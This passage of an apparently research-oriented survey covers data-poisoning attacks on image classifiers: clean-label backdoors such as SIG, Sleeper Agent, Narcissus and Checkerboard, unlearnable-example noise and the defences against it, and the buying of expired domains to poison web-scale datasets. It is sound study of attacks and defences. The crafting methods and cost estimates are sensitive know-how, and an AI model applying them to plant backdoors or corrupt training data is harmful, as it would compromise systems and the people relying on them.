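Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, showed how to compute exact gradients through an entire training run, even for very large models. They used this for an availability attack rather than a targeted one, and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%. This 14-point drop is more than twice that of any generator-based attack described earlier on a freshly trained CIFAR-10 victim. However, the gradients from standard training routines were mostly unhelpful until they modified the routine, and a poisoner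 can't normally change how the victim trains.

*Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) uses approximate influence functions for a targeted attack. Influence functions estimate how a slight change to a training image would shift a model's weights and, through them, its prediction for one image. They require the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, which made early attacks on deep networks so computationally demanding. *Infusion* replaces it with a close relative of KFAC, the layer-by-layer approximation that had already sped up availability attacks. The method first finds the training images with the most influence on the target, then alters them, whatever their class.

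The researchers altered 100 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images to try to make the model assign each of 200 test images to each of the ten classes in turn. The chosen class came first in 10% of attempts before the attack, because one of the ten classes was always the model's existing answer, and in 37% afterwards. Excluding the attempts in which the chosen class already came first, the attack succeeded at least 30% of the time. In some experiments it worked about as well as simply inserting 100 mislabelled copies of the test image.

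Those results are not comparable with the from-scratch figures for gradient matching, because the victim was a very small network that had already trained on clean data for nine passes and saw the altered images only in the tenth. The effect faded when Rosser and colleagues retrained the network for longer, and it transferred only weakly and unevenly between two network designs.

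## Backdoors that keep the correct label

Gradient matching works with correct labels, but each set of poisons targets only one chosen image. A clean-label backdoor would work on any image that carries the trigger, without the false labels that make a stamped backdoor easy to spot. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) first stamped a trigger on CIFAR-10 images of the target class and left the labels unchanged. Even with 1,250 stamped images, a quarter of the class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes, whereas about 75 images had been enough with false labels.

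### Why the network ignores the trigger

If an image of a cat is stamped with a trigger and labelled "dog", the trigger is the only feature in the image that predicts the label. If the stamped image shows a dog instead, the network can predict the label from the dog itself, so training does little to make it learn the trigger.

In the logistic-regression formula for stamped triggers, the change to the trigger pixel's weight is proportional to 1 minus the probability the model gives the image's label. If the model gives a stamped dog labelled "dog" a 99% probability of being a dog, the difference is 0.01. If it gives a stamped cat labelled "dog" a 1% probability of being a dog, the difference is 0.99, so the mislabelled image moves the weight 99 times as far.

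The trigger also needs a stronger effect at test time than in training, because it must outweigh a clear picture of another class. Training on a mislabelled cat that carries the trigger teaches the network to favour the trigger over the picture, but in a correctly labelled poison the two always indicate the same class.

### Making the picture harder to learn from

Turner and colleagues therefore made the picture harder for a model to classify. Their better method changes the pixels slightly so that a surrogate model no longer recognises the dog, although a person still does. The attacker then adds the trigger. Turner and colleagues capped the total change at about 5 out of 255 per pixel value if spread evenly, though single values could change more.

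With 75 of these poisoned images, 0.15% of the training set, the attack's success rate passed 50% for half of the classes. When the researchers measured the loss on the poisoned images without the trigger, it stayed high throughout training, which confirms that the network relied on the trigger to classify them.

Their other method, which used a GAN to blend each picture with one from another class, worked less well. Turner and colleagues suspect that the blended images were too blurry to show any class clearly, so the model could classify them by learning only a weak link to the trigger. The first method adds features of a wrong class, which the trigger has to outweigh, as it must at test time. An experiment with random noise fits this explanation, since adding a little noise to the poisoned images generally helped the attack and adding a lot hurt it.

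These results are for a visible black-and-white pattern in one corner of the image. A much fainter version needed about 300 images. Ordinary random cropping and flipping made a trigger in a single corner almost useless.

Turner and colleagues don't report a crafting time, but their procedure takes 100 steps per image. Crafting 300 poisons therefore takes 30,000 forward and backward passes, fewer than one epoch of training on CIFAR-10. Most of the computation goes into training the surrogate to resist small pixel changes, which is slower than ordinary training. A surrogate with a different design, trained on other images, also worked, but less well.

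### A fixed wave

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, did without a surrogate. Their attack, usually called SIG, adds the same faint pattern to every poison. For traffic signs, the pattern is a wave that runs across the image:

value added in column *j* = Δ · sin(2π*fj*/*m*).

Here *m* is the image's width in pixels, *f* is the number of waves that fit across it, and Δ is the largest change to any pixel value. For handwritten digits, which have a plain dark background, the trigger was a ramp that gradually brightens from one side to the other.

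The attacker saves computing time but needs many more images. In the digit tests, Barni and colleagues altered 20% to 40% of the target class, or about 1,200 to 2,400 images. With the digit 4 as the target and the ramp equally strong in training and testing, the attack succeeded 23% of the time when 20% of the class was altered and 69% of the time when 40% was. For the digit 9, the rates were 67% and 91%. Success fell rapidly when less than 20% of the class was altered.

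The attack on traffic signs altered 20% of the images in one class, changing pixel values by at most 20/255. Across four target signs, its success rate ranged from 26% to 73% with the weakest wave added at test time, and from 78% to 93% with the strongest. These figures overstate the attack's overall success because they average only the seven of 15 classes on which it worked best.

Altering too many of a class's images can also backfire. Barni and colleagues point out that the trigger should be sufficient for the network to predict the class, but not necessary. When Turner and colleagues put their trigger on all 5,000 images of a class, the network stopped recognising that class in images without the trigger.

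### Keeping the trigger out of the training data

Both of those attacks put the trigger in the poisons, where a careful reviewer might find it. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, adapted feature collision to keep the trigger out of the training set. The attacker pastes the trigger on images from a source class, such as cats, then alters pictures of dogs until their features match those of the triggered cats. The attacker uses new cat images and trigger positions at each step of the alteration, so that the poisons represent triggered cats in general.

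Saha and colleagues needed about five minutes on one GPU to make 100 poisoned images. They made 400 and kept the best 100, so a full attack took about 20 minutes, not counting the time to train the public feature extractor they downloaded.

Each test classifier had to tell two ImageNet classes apart. The victim retrained only the last layer, using 800 clean images of the target class and the 100 poisons. The classifier then misclassified 56% of triggered source images, compared with 58% when the attacker used the same number of visibly stamped, mislabelled images. The results are close because the last layer receives only features as input, so a dog image with the features of a triggered cat is nearly the same training example as a triggered cat image labelled "dog".

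As with other feature collisions, this advantage shrinks when the extractor changes. When Saha and colleagues matched features from an earlier layer, retraining three layers instead of one cut the share of misclassified images from 50% to 35%. The attack was also weaker with more classes. On a 1,000-class model, it succeeded 36% of the time with 400 poisons and 63% with 1,000.

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) replaced feature collision with gradient matching to attack networks trained from scratch. The attacker matches the average gradient for many triggered images of a source class, each paired with the false label, rather than the gradient for one target image. With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images (1% of the training set) and a perturbation bound of 16/255, the attack succeeded 85% of the time on an 18-layer network. Hidden Trigger and the attack by Turner and colleagues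 each averaged about 4% under the same limits. The test put the latter at a disadvantage, because its trigger was designed to be visible but had to stay within the same bound.

Gradient matching alone reached only 34%. The rest came from choosing the training images with the largest gradients and from retraining the surrogate on the poisons four times during crafting, which kept it closer to the trained victim model. Retraining makes the attack slow, because the surrogate trains for 40 passes through the data at first and 40 more each time. The total is 200 passes, two and a half times as many as for the victim.

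On ImageNet, the attack altered about 0.05% of the training set and succeeded 44% of the time with retraining and 22% without it. The two rounds of retraining take 160 passes, or roughly nine days on one processor at the rate of about 80 minutes per pass implied by the Witches' Brew estimate. A one-image attack takes four hours.

Sleeper Agent's success also depends heavily on the budget, the bound and the surrogate. On CIFAR-10, its success rate fell to 25% with 50 poisons, and to 37% with 500 poisons at a bound of 8/255. Poisons crafted on one 18-layer surrogate succeeded only 29% to 32% of the time against two other designs. The backdoor works for one source class, so a trigger that makes the classifier label dogs as cats may not affect how it labels a truck. Souri and colleagues report that results varied widely between pairs of classes.

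### Optimising the trigger

*Narcissus* (2022) optimises the trigger without otherwise changing the image. The attacker trains a surrogate model, then searches for one faint pattern that increases the model's confidence that an image belongs to the target class. A victim network is likely to learn this pattern even from correctly labelled images, because the pattern already resembles evidence for the class. The attacker needs examples of the target class but none from the victim's other classes.

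The paper reports high success from poisoning 0.05% of the training data or less, which would be at most 25 images on CIFAR-10. It puts the success rate at 30 to 64 times that of older clean-label attacks. Since a rate can't exceed 100%, the older attacks succeeded at most about 3% of the time in those tests, and the ratio is high mainly because they did so badly with so few images.

Later papers report different success rates for Narcissus. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) lists 0.05% as the smallest budget that gives it more than 90% success, against 0.40% for Turner and colleagues' attack. But it also lists 7% for BadNets, which Turner and colleagues found very effective at 0.15%, so these thresholds depend strongly on the set-up. In a 2026 comparison described below, Narcissus succeeded only 50.1% of the time with 500 poisoned images, or 1% of the training set.

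### A pattern chosen by formula

In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) returned to fixed patterns and asked whether theory could pick a better one than SIG's wave, which was a reasonable guess. They are a different team from the Yang and colleagues who built the 2017 poison generator.

One proposal is to make the trigger large relative to the natural variation of images. Photographs differ greatly in some ways, such as whether the left half is brighter than the right, so a faint trigger of that kind is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. They differ much less in how each pixel compares with the one beside it, so a change of the same size stands out more there.

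To measure this, they imagine adding one pattern to every clean image and ask how well a single weighted sum of pixel values could separate the clean images from the altered ones. For any such sum, the separability is

(difference between the two averages)² / (variance of the clean images + variance of the altered images).

Suppose a trigger shifts the sum by 10. If the sum has a standard deviation of 50 across clean images, the separability is 10² / (50² + 50²) = 0.02. If the standard deviation is 5, the separability is 10² / (5² + 5²) = 2, a hundred times as high.

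Adding a fixed pattern moves every image equally, so the two variances are the same. The best possible weighted sum then gives

separability = (*α*²/2) · *δ*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *δ*.

Here *δ* is the pattern, with values between −1 and 1, and *α* is its strength. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how pixel values vary together across images. Its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives the most weight to directions in which images vary least.

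An attacker without the training data doesn't know Σ, so Yang and colleagues replace its inverse with the general assumption that pixels in photographs tend to resemble their neighbours above, below and to either side. They also apply the same change to red, green and blue, so the pattern alters brightness and not colour. Under these assumptions, the measure grows with the squared difference between each pair of neighbouring values in the pattern. The difference is largest when one value is −1 and the other is 1. Only a checkerboard of single pixels achieves this for every pair, because its values alternate both horizontally and vertically.

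The attacker therefore needs no images, model or search to find the pattern, but still needs access to images in the target class to add the pattern to some of them.

The derivation explains only part of the attack's success. Yang and colleagues compared several patterns on CIFAR-10 with the same budget and bound:

| Pattern | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.64% |
| Best pattern found from the real covariance, colour changes allowed | 10.23% |
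| Horizontal stripes | 58.44% |
| Vertical stripes | 84.01% |
| Best pattern found from the real covariance, brightness only | 93.48% |
| Checkerboard | 95.72% |

The separability measure is useful for finding candidate patterns, but it doesn't reliably predict what a network will learn. The colour pattern found by the search did far worse in training than the brightness-only one, even though allowing colour changes gives the search more patterns to choose from, so the most separable pattern overall must score at least as high as the best brightness-only pattern. Vertical stripes also beat horizontal ones by 26 points, although the assumption about neighbouring pixels gives them equal scores on a square image. Yang and colleagues treat what a network will learn as a separate question, to be settled by experiment.

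### Twenty images and a tenth of a second

The experiments used an 18-layer network trained from scratch. Altering 20 CIFAR-10 images (0.04% of the training set, or 0.4% of the target class) with a bound of 10/255 gave the attack a 95.72% success rate. Clean accuracy was 94.55%, about the same as without poisons. An unpoisoned network classified at most 5.20% of triggered images as the target class, so the poisons caused nearly all of the effect. Across all ten target classes, the success rate averaged 93.04% and was never below 90.35%, so the high success rate did not depend on which class was targeted.

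A single altered image gave a success rate of 74.41%. This is surprising given the earlier failures, because the network could have learned that image's class from the 4,999 others. All of these figures come from the attack's inventors, and an independent test would be especially useful for the one-image result.

Crafting the poisons took less than 0.1 seconds on every dataset. Competing optimised attacks generally took between 1,000 and 100,000 seconds (about 17 minutes to 28 hours) on the same graphics processor.

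That factor applies to an attacker who starts without a trained surrogate, because the timings include training any surrogate the attack needs. Perturbing 20 small images at Turner and colleagues' 100 steps per image should take seconds, so surrogate training must account for almost all of their attack's measured time. An attacker can avoid most of that time by downloading a suitable surrogate or reusing one they trained earlier. Downloading saves less time for Sleeper Agent, which retrains the surrogate on each new set of poisons.

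SIG was also below 0.1 seconds, so the speed itself was not new in 2026. Earlier fast attacks had needed far more images.

### How fair was the comparison?

In their main comparison, Yang and colleagues gave almost all the attacks the same budget and perturbation bound, both chosen for the study. With a budget of only 20 CIFAR-10 images, most rival attacks had almost no effect. In an appendix, they raised the budget to 500 images and ran each rival at its published settings, and the results were very different.

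| Attack | Crafting time, all datasets | Success with 20 poisons, same bound | Success with 500 poisons, published settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Roughly 1,000 seconds or more | 0.57% | 23.12% |
| SIG | Under 0.1 seconds | 0.36% | 92.5% |
| Sleeper Agent | Roughly 1,000 seconds or more | 0.70% | 61.3% |
| Narcissus | Roughly 1,000 seconds or more | 0.53% | 50.1% |
| Checkerboard | Under 0.1 seconds | 95.72% | 100% |

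With 500 poisoned images, SIG's simple wave from 2019 came within 8 points of Checkerboard and beat all three optimised attacks in the table. Three newer attacks that use learned triggers or optimised poisons also scored between 90% and 94%. An attacker who can alter a tenth of a class therefore gains little from using Checkerboard. Checkerboard's advantage is that it still works when the attacker can alter only a few images.

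The second comparison has weaknesses too. Checkerboard used a bound of 16/255 throughout, while the other attacks' bounds varied. Sleeper Agent's 61.3% is well below the 85% in its own paper, perhaps because this test used a single pair of classes. Part of the gap for Narcissus may arise because it makes the trigger stronger at test time than in training. Making Checkerboard's test pattern one and a half times as strong raised its one-image result from 74.41% to 95.87%.

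### Where the attack needs more

The 20-image result does not carry over to larger pictures. On a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and about 129,000 images, Yang and colleagues altered 520 images and raised the bound to 16/255, for a success rate of 83.76%. With 460 images, the rate fell to 59.23%. The 520 images are only 0.4% of the training set, but they are 40% of the target class. The attack takes little computing time on this dataset, but few outsiders could supply two fifths of the pictures in a class.

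Here, Checkerboard also did not beat BAAT, which uses a generative model to edit what a picture shows and reached 93.40% with the same number of images. However, BAAT has no perturbation bound, and its poisoned pictures differed much more from the originals. Among attacks held to the same bound as Checkerboard, the best rival was COMBAT, which trains a generator to produce its triggers and reached 57.68%.

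The attack's success also depended on the type of network. With 20 poisons, its success rate was between 89% and 99% on four convolutional networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, but only 35.77% on a small vision transformer. With 100 poisons, the rate on the transformer rose to 53.58%. The transformer had also learned the ordinary task less well, with a clean accuracy of about 84%, and Yang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is too small to train such networks properly.

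Their fine-tuning test supports that explanation. They took three newer or larger networks pretrained on ImageNet and retrained every layer on the poisoned 100-class subset. Swin-T, a transformer, reached 79.21%, close to the 82.13% and 84.51% of the two convolutional networks. Pretraining had included clean images of these classes, so the result also shows that earlier clean training does not protect a model from this backdoor. The test did not cover classes that were new to the networks.

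None of the 19 published defences that Yang and colleagues tested consistently removed the backdoor without a substantial loss of usefulness. Ordinary JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, was more effective against the default pattern. At one common quality level, it cut the attack's success rate below 1% and lowered clean accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-10 and less than half a point on the ImageNet subset. Compression is not a dependable defence, because an attacker who expects it can choose a different pattern. But the result shows that everyday software can disable a trigger made of single-pixel differences.

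## Noise that makes a whole dataset useless for training

Availability attacks do little damage when the attacker controls only a small part of the data, as with the generator-based attacks that had a 3% poison budget. From 2019 on, researchers dropped that limit and added faint noise to every training image. The labels stay correct and the images look normal, but a network trained on them does little better than chance on clean images, and sometimes worse than chance.

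Altering every image in a training set is hard for an outsider but possible for the owner of the images, so most of this research presents the noise as protection against scrapers, people who copy images from the web without permission. The "attacker" is then the owner, and the "victim" is the scraper who trains a model on the copied images.

### Three ways to optimise the noise

*Learning to Confuse* (Feng, Cai and Zhou, 2019) introduced DeepConfuse, a method that trains an autoencoder to take a clean image and output the noise to add to it. A surrogate classifier trains on the noisy images alongside the autoencoder. At each stage of that training, the surrogate takes one more step on noisy images, and the method then adjusts the autoencoder's weights to raise the surrogate's loss on clean images. The whole cycle runs 500 times, each time with a new surrogate.

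On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation bound of about 8/255, the noise lowered a small network's accuracy from 77.28% to 28.77%. On MNIST, with a larger bound of about 77/255, accuracy fell from 99.32% to 0.25%, far below the 10% that guessing would give. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, wrote that training the autoencoder takes five to seven GPU-days for simple datasets.

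*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021, a different team from MetaPoison's) reversed the goal by adding "error-minimising" noise, which lowers the loss on the training images. An image with a loss near zero has a gradient near zero, so it barely changes the weights, and the network learns little from what the picture shows. The method alternates between training a surrogate for a few steps and adjusting the noise to lower the surrogate's loss, until the surrogate classifies nearly every noisy image correctly.

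The owner can make a separate pattern for each image or one pattern for each class. With a bound of 8/255, separate patterns cut an 18-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 95% to 19.93%, and class patterns cut it to 16.42%. Crafting separate patterns took about 60% as much computation as training one model on the data, while class patterns took about 10%.

Fowl and colleagues used the noise from ordinary evasion attacks. They changed each training image until a trained classifier misclassified it, but kept the correct label. If a picture of a dog contains faint features that the classifier associates with cats, a new network trained on that picture under the label "dog" learns to associate those features with dogs. It then misclassifies real cats as dogs.

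This "adversarial" noise lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.56% to 6.25%. On the full ImageNet dataset, noise that pushed each class towards one chosen other class lowered accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%, or to 3.57% with a bound of only 4/255. Fowl and colleagues confirmed the explanation by giving each noisy CIFAR-10 image the label that the original classifier assigned to it, which raised accuracy on clean images from 6.25% to 75.69%. When they also removed every picture of a cat from the relabelled data, the network could still recognise clean images of cats, having learned to do so from the noise on other images.

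Earlier in 2021, Huang and colleagues tried adversarial noise and concluded that it could not stop a network from learning when each image had its own pattern. They probably got this result because they optimised the noise too weakly, using 20 steps per image where Fowl and colleagues used 250. In Fowl and colleagues' tests, noise made with one step left accuracy at 76%, while 50 steps cut it to 17%.

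On CIFAR-10, 250 optimisation steps per image take as many passes through a network as 250 epochs of training. Fowl and colleagues needed about 24 GPU-hours (six hours on four GPUs), including training the surrogate. They could cut this to about three GPU-hours by using a pretrained model and optimising each image from one starting point instead of several.

### A shortcut from noise to label

These methods all work, although their goals differ and are partly opposite. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, looked for something the noise patterns had in common. They trained a linear classifier on the noise alone, giving each pattern the label of its image. It classified between 91.5% and 100% of the patterns correctly, compared with 49.9% for clean CIFAR-10 pictures. Straight boundaries are therefore enough to separate the noise by class, although they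 cannot separate the pictures.

Such faint noise can outweigh the picture because it adds up across the image, while much of the picture's own variation cancels out. Suppose the noise for one class raises half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 6 and lowers the other half by 6, always in the same pattern. The total of the first half minus the total of the second then rises by 6 × 3,072 = 18,432. If the picture's own values varied independently with a standard deviation of 60, this difference would have a standard deviation of only 60 × √3,072, or about 3,300. Real pixels resemble their neighbours, so that standard deviation depends on the pattern, but the principle still holds.

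The noise therefore works as a shortcut, like a backdoor trigger for every class that appears on every image. Unlike a clean-label backdoor attack, this leaves no clean images of the same class for the model to learn from.

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) found that within ten passes through the data, the gradients from noisy images were nearly at right angles to those from their clean versions. A training step on the noisy images then hardly changes the loss on clean ones, by the same approximation that explains gradient matching.

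### Noise made without a model

If the noise only has to provide a shortcut, a dataset's owner can create one directly. Yu and colleagues gave each class its own corner of a many-dimensional cube, picked random points around that corner, and turned each point into a grid of faint square patches. Without the patches, the noise had little effect on networks trained with random cropping and flipping.

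This noise lowered accuracy from 94.69% to 13.54% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.7% to 11.0% on 100 classes of ImageNet. Generating it took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor for either dataset, whereas the optimised methods needed more than 28,000 seconds (almost eight hours) on a GPU for the ImageNet classes.

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, gave each class a rule instead of a region. In an autoregressive process, each new value is a weighted sum of earlier ones. A simple example is the rule "take the average of the last two values". Starting from 4 and 8, it produces 6, 7 and 6.5. Starting from 10 and 2, it produces 6, 4 and 5. The sequences look unrelated, but for any three neighbouring values in either one,

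½ · first + ½ · second − third = 0.

A filter with the weights ½, ½ and −1 therefore detects the rule whatever the starting values are. Convolutional networks consist largely of such filters, which slide across the image. In the actual noise, each value depends on eight neighbours in a 3 × 3 window, and the first rows and columns are random. The noise differs from image to image but follows the same rules throughout a class.

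The noise lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 93.62% to 11.75%. The same ten sets of rules lowered accuracy to 6.77% and 11.65% on two other ten-class datasets. Finding the rules took about 11 hours on one processor, but an owner has to do it only once and can then make noise for any picture without seeing the rest of the dataset. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues limited the total size of the noise instead of the largest change to a pixel value. When they limited the largest change to 8/255, accuracy fell only to 20.49%.

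| Noise | Crafting time for CIFAR-10 | Accuracy after training on clean / noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConfuse | 5 to 7 GPU-days | 77.28% / 28.77% |
| Error-minimising, separate patterns | About 1 GPU-hour | 94.77% / 19.93% |
| Adversarial | 1 to 24 GPU-hours | 94.56% / 6.25% |
| Yu and colleagues' patches | Under 3 seconds | 94.69% / 13.54% |
| Autoregressive | 11 processor-hours, once | 93.62% / 11.75% |

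The two one-hour figures come from Yu and colleagues, who timed the older methods on a single fast GPU.

Autoregressive noise also showed that the straight-line explanation was incomplete. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) found that a linear classifier could sort only 39.58% of the autoregressive patterns, a lower share than for the clean pictures. Noise that a linear classifier can separate is enough for an attack, but other simple patterns also work. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) compared many kinds of noise and found almost no correlation (0.03) between how easily a linear classifier separates the noise and how much damage it does. A measure based on mutual information, which is how much one quantity reveals about another, correlated much more strongly with the damage (0.78).

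### When some images stay clean

Crafting the noise can take seconds, but the owner has to alter almost the whole dataset. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 when part of the dataset stayed clean. The third column gives the accuracy of a network trained on the clean part alone.

| Noise | Share left clean | Clean part only | Clean and noisy images together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, separate patterns | 80% | 93.75% | 94.38% |
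| Error-minimising, separate patterns | 20% | 84.30% | 86.85% |
| Adversarial | 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% |
| Autoregressive | 20% | 87.90% | 83.28% |
| Autoregressive | 5% | 74.97% | 62.69% |

Error-minimising noise on 40,000 of the 50,000 images lowered the network's accuracy by only about 8 points, less than deleting those images would have, so it is a poor way to ruin a model. The result is still encouraging for an owner who wants the altered images to be useless, because a scraper gains little from adding them to the clean ones. With autoregressive noise, adding the noisy 95% of the data to the clean 5% lowered accuracy by 12 points, though a scraper who noticed this could leave the noisy images out.

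The noise also works on a single class if the owner alters every image in it. When Yu and colleagues altered one CIFAR-10 class, accuracy on that class fell to 2.7%, while accuracy on the other nine stayed at 94.7%. This matters for face recognition, where each person is a class. Huang and colleagues altered the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a dataset. The trained system recognised those 50 in 16% of clean photographs and everyone else in 86%. With Fowl and colleagues' adversarial noise, recognition of the 50 fell to 8%.

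The protection was much weaker against systems that decide whether two photographs show the same person, because they need only good facial features, which they can learn from other people's pictures. These systems still worked well on the 50 protected people, and their accuracy fell to near chance only when Huang and colleagues altered everybody's photographs. Friends who post unaltered pictures of a protected person would also weaken the protection.

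### Who would use it

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that a hostile outsider could alter an entire dataset, and more likely that a private owner would want to release one safely. A large platform is probably best placed to do this. Fowl and colleagues suggest that a social media company could add noise to every photograph before displaying it and keep the clean originals for its own models. DeepConfuse was intended for an organisation that shares internal data for academic checking but doesn't want the recipient to build a working product from it.

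Artists have a similar motive, since scrapers collect artwork without consent, but one artist's pictures are a tiny part of a large training set. Artists can better resist textual inversion, a technique that teaches an existing image generator a new subject or style from a handful of pictures. Those pictures may all come from one artist, who can alter them all before publishing.

### Training through the noise

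The best-known countermeasure is adversarial training. At every step, the scraper changes each image slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then trains the network on the changed images. The network can't rely on a faint pattern if small changes keep erasing it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) compare this with a simpler method, orthogonal projection. The scraper first trains a linear classifier on the noisy images. This classifier mostly picks up the noise, so the scraper then removes from every image the patterns the classifier relied on.

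The table gives the accuracy of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 in their tests.

| Training images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.37% | 87.16% | 90.16% |
| Error-minimising, one pattern per class | 14.49% | 85.56% | 89.98% |
| Error-minimising, separate patterns | 24.56% | 85.64% | 65.17% |
| Yu and colleagues' patches | 25.75% | 86.18% | 87.99% |
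| Adversarial noise | 7.96% | 85.32% | 14.74% |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.77% | 84.09% | 13.03% |
| One altered pixel plus error-minimising noise | 20.11% | 12.22% | 39.43% |

Adversarial training undid every kind of noise except one, a combination that changes one pixel by a large amount in every image of a class. Adversarial training covers only small changes. Projection takes far less computation but works reliably only on noise that a linear classifier can find. *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) proposed non-linear methods for the rest.

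*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) designed noise for data owners that lowers the loss even when the scraper uses adversarial training. In the 2023 tests, changing a few training settings was enough to defeat this noise, and the classifier reached 87.07% accuracy.

None of these methods restored the scraper's accuracy to the 94% that ordinary training reaches on clean images, and adversarial training takes several times as much computation. The loss of accuracy is larger on harder data. Fowl and colleagues cite a 50-layer network whose ImageNet accuracy drops from 76.13% to 47.91% with adversarial training, even without any noise in the data.

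A network with low accuracy can still have learned something from the pictures. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took networks trained on noisy data, kept their feature extractors fixed and retrained the last layer on 5,000 clean images. Networks trained on adversarial noise then reached 69.99% accuracy, compared with 35.97% for an untrained network. Error-minimising class patterns protected the pictures better, keeping accuracy to 34.09%.

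### Pretrained models and compression

The experiments so far trained networks from scratch, but most developers now start from a pretrained model. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned every layer of an 18-layer network pretrained on ImageNet. The network already had features for recognising objects, so it relied less on the shortcut. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) likewise treats fine-tuning as the realistic case and tests the noise with different layers kept fixed.

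Li and colleagues also compressed the noisy pictures as JPEG files. A quality setting of 90 compresses them only mildly, and 10 leaves obvious blemishes. The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

| Training images | No compression | JPEG quality 90 | JPEG quality 50 | JPEG quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.10% | 82.64% | 80.03% | 73.95% |
| Error-minimising noise | 61.82% | 68.22% | 69.91% | 74.46% |
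| Yu and colleagues' patches | 54.20% | 55.47% | 63.48% | 71.00% |
| GUE, a newer optimised noise | 23.17% | 60.94% | 68.39% | 72.88% |
| BAIT, Li and colleagues' own noise | 14.40% | 15.91% | 17.12% | 68.08% |

Pretraining alone undid much of the older noise's effect, and even mild compression nearly tripled accuracy on GUE. Many websites compress uploaded pictures automatically, so an owner could lose protection even if no scraper tries to remove it. Compression also works against noise meant to stop image generators. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) found that compression at a quality setting of 25 replaced the optimised pattern with something close to random error.

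BAIT holds up much better because it trains the noise to override what a picture shows. The owner adds the noise pattern meant for "cat" to pictures of other things and adjusts it until a pretrained surrogate classifies them as cats. The surrogate also keeps training on correctly matched pictures and patterns, so the noise has to work even as the surrogate learns the real classes. The owner then adds the finished "cat" pattern to real pictures of cats, where it is a stronger cue for the network being trained than the cat itself.

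The result still needs independent tests. Li and colleagues' pretrained network reached only 84.10% on clean images, about ten points below a good network trained from scratch, so a scraper who fine-tuned more thoroughly might get a different result. BAIT was also less effective on harder tasks. On 100 ImageNet classes that the network had not seen in pretraining, BAIT reduced accuracy to 24.22%, compared with 1% for guessing. The older kinds of noise left accuracy between 38% and 59%.

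Training without labels may also get around the noise. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give two altered copies of one picture similar features, and different pictures different features. A link between noise and label doesn't directly help with that task. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022) therefore introduced noise designed to work both with and without labels. But in Li and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 test, this noise was the weakest of all against a pretrained network, which reached 82.72% accuracy, almost the same as on clean pictures.

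### Pictures that nobody can recall

Owners can improve the noise only on pictures they have not yet published. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues stress that a published picture must withstand both present and future countermeasures, because a scraper can keep a copy and train on it again years later. New countermeasures keep appearing, such as the one in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026).

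The argument for using the noise anyway is that it can be almost free to make and forces scrapers to spend effort or accept lower accuracy. This is reasonable for a platform that can add it to every picture it displays, but weaker for someone whose privacy depends on the noise, since one successful countermeasure is enough to expose the pictures. Error-minimising noise from 2021 still ruins a network trained from scratch in the ordinary way, but by 2026 a scraper with a free pretrained model and a JPEG converter could reach 74% accuracy on the same pictures, matching the result on clean pictures compressed to the same degree.

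## Getting poisoned images into web-scale datasets

Every attack described so far starts with the poisoned images already in the training set. Getting them there also costs money, but most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker has already done it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images from the open web.

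### Lists of addresses

A dataset of billions of pictures fills hundreds of terabytes, and its maintainers rarely own the copyright. Many maintainers therefore publish only a table of web addresses and captions, and users download the pictures themselves. LAION-5B, released in 2022, lists more than five billion pictures this way.

The pictures can change after publication even though the table of image addresses stays the same, so someone who downloads the dataset two years later gets whatever is at each address by then. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this change split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different pictures at the same address.

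If the owner of a domain, the name that identifies a website, stops paying the renewal fee, an outsider can register it and choose what every image address on that site returns. The outsider can't change the dataset's captions or add rows to its table.

Even with this limit, an attacker can create a false label by replacing the original picture with an unrelated one, because the caption still describes the original. This is enough for the simplest dirty-label attacks, which take almost no effort to craft.

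### Where the $60 figure comes from

Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each of ten datasets for less than $60 a year by buying expired domains. They looked up the datasets' domains in May and August 2022, from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired only if every lookup failed. They counted an expired domain as buyable only if a registrar (a company that sells domain registrations) listed it for sale, and they left out names that resellers were holding. They then added up the prices, as of July 2023, starting with the domains that offered the most images per dollar.

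For LAION-400M, which has about 400 million images, that share is

400,000,000 × 0.0001 = 40,000 images,

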